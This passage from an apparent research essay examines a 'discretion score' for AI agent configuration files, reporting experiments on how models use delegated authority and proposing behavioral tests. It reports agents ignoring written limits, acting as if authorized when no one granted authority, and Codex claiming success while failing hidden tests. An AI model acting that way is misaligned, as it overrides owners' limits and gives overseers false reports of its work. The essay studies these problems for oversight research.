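Option C has the highest total rating, 10, but the first person would hate it. Option D has the highest minimum rating, since both people rate it 4. Du told GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus that they could decide how to combine the ratings. GPT and Qwen picked C, and Claude picked D.

Du used 1,200 cases in which the two methods led to different options, half with invented ratings and half with real film ratings. Each model saw every case under three sets of instructions. When the users kept the choice of method, the models made a recommendation in 1 of 3,600 responses and otherwise returned the question to the users. When the users delegated the choice, the models always made a recommendation. When the instructions didn't mention who should choose, the models still made one 93% to 98% of the time.

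The next table shows how often the models picked the option with the highest total. Each comparison uses the same cases with and without the grant.

| Model | Invented ratings: no instruction | Invented ratings: delegated | Film ratings: no instruction | Film ratings: delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 82% | 56% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | 54% | 27% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59% | 81% | 61% | 86% |

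With the invented ratings, the grant moved GPT away from the highest total by about 14 points and moved Claude toward it by about 9 points and Qwen by about 22. When Du told the models which method to use, all three were right every time, so the difference between them wasn't due to some being unable to do the arithmetic.

Part of the shift may come from the wording, because the delegating prompt also asked for a short explanation. The models also changed their choice in 8% to 20% of cases when Du repeated an identical prompt. The experiment tested single answers about ratings, with no tools or files, so it shows that a grant can affect models differently, but not how large the differences would be for a coding agent.

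The models' high rate of recommendations when given no instruction is also a problem for the discretion formula, which counts silence as a lack of authority. The models mostly acted as if they had authority unless somebody withheld it. Adding a grant would raise the delegation ratio but hardly change whether they made the choice, while adding a constraint changed it almost completely.

### Comparing scores across agents

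Suppose two companies use the same files, one with a GPT agent and the other with a Claude agent, and both configurations score 0.20. The owners have delegated equally in writing, but the agents may still act differently because they differ in which instructions they obey and how they use their discretion.

A difference in scores can be misleading for the same reason. If one agent obeys its ten limits 55% of the time and another obeys its seven limits 80% of the time, the two are about equally restrained (10 × 0.55 = 5.5 and 7 × 0.80 = 5.6). Multiplying each agent's number of constraints by its average compliance doesn't reliably correct for this, because the average isn't stable. McMillan found compliance rates from 45% to 84% across tasks for one trivial instruction, and Yang and colleagues found larger gaps between types of rules.

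Comparisons are safer if the agent, the model version and the permission mode stay the same. A company can then check whether last month's edits widened its agents' written authority without a change of model affecting the result. It still needs evidence that the agents' behavior changes when the score does.

### A behavioral test of the score

None of these experiments tested a discretion score, but they suggest how to test one. A researcher would change a single provision in a configuration and run the agent on the same tasks with both versions. Yang and colleagues did something similar when they added one quoted rule to AGENTS.md. Before the runs, the researcher would publish the change in the score, the expected change in behavior and the analysis code, as Dhuri did.

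The table shows four possible changes to the shop's configuration, which has a type-based score of 0.200 and a frequency-based score of 0.150. In the first two, a neutral line replaces the provision, so the total stays at 20 provisions.

| Change | Type-based score | Frequency-based score | Expected behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "You must ask before deleting files" | 0.200 | 0.165 | More deletions without asking |
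| Remove "You may update packages without asking" | 0.167 | 0.125 | More requests before updates |
| Replace all six grants with `Bash(*)` | 0.044 | 0.022 | Fewer requests for approval |
| Add ten lines of background | 0.133 | 0.133 | No change |

The two scores respond differently to the first change. The type-based score stays the same because other provisions still require approval, so it would miss any increase in the number of files the agent deletes. Both scores should give the wrong result for the wildcard, since they fall while the agent's freedom grows. The test could also show whether the share of actions the agent can take on its own is a better measure.

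The second prediction could easily fail. Du's results suggest that the agent might update packages without asking even when no line mentions them, in which case removing the grant will make no difference.

The permission mode has to fit the provision being tested. To test a prose instruction, the researcher should turn approval prompts off and run the agent in a sealed container, so that only the instruction could make it ask. To test a permission rule, the researcher should leave the prompts on and use a script that records each request and always gives the same answer. Every version should also run with and without any extra filter. Dhuri planned this, but in all the tests that used the server, a script error put the filter in front of every run with the rules file and every run without a file. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the file changed how often agents got through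 on their own.

The tasks must give the agent a reason to do what the provision covers, because a rule about deleting files has no measurable effect in a task with nothing to delete. The researcher should count actions from the system's logs rather than the agent's own report. In 11 of the 36 steps that Codex completed with Dhuri's rules file, it reported success while failing most of the hidden tests.

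Such a test needs many runs. McMillan could reliably detect a 15-point change with 50 sessions per version, but many of those sessions produced more than a dozen functions to check. If each session offers only one chance to delete a file, a test with 50 sessions per version can reliably detect only changes of about 28 points or more when the rate is near 50%. With 15 runs per version, Dhuri couldn't reach a verdict on any of the predictions about forbidden actions.

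Testing one provision also gives little evidence about the score as a whole. A researcher could test 30 changes, each with a predicted direction. Random guessing would get 20 or more right about 5% of the time, so 20 could be the pass mark. The test should cover at least two agents, because the score might predict the behavior of one but not the other.

If removing a prose limit has no effect, the researcher can put the same limit in the permission file and run the tasks again. If the agent keeps trying the action and the software blocks it, the agent had been ignoring the instruction. If it never tries, the tasks gave it no reason to, and the result is not evidence for or against the score.

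### Why written authority may still be worth measuring

A defender of the score could answer that it was not meant to predict behavior. Epstein and O'Halloran scored what Congress wrote, not what agencies did afterward. An agency may ignore a duty to consult or stretch a vague power, but the law still shows how much authority Congress chose to give it.

I think this is right for questions about the people who write the files, such as whether banks delegate less to their agents than software companies do. Judging an agent's behavior also requires knowing what its files authorize. A log might show that an agent deleted 40 files without asking, but only the configuration shows whether it was allowed to. If deletions double in a month, the owner needs to know whether somebody relaxed the rules or the agent stopped following them.

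The reply doesn't help somebody who wants to know which agents are likely to cause damage. The comparison with statutes is also weaker than it seems, because courts can overturn an agency's decision if the agency skips a required step, while there is no such check on an agent that ignores a line in AGENTS.md unless somebody builds one. McMillan points out that the owner may never notice.

Owners may also write more limits because their agent keeps ignoring the existing ones. The files with the most limits would then belong to some of the least obedient agents, and an agent whose file scores low could still act with a lot of freedom. Researchers could estimate how common this is by using the files' edit histories to compare the dates of new limits with the incidents that came before them.
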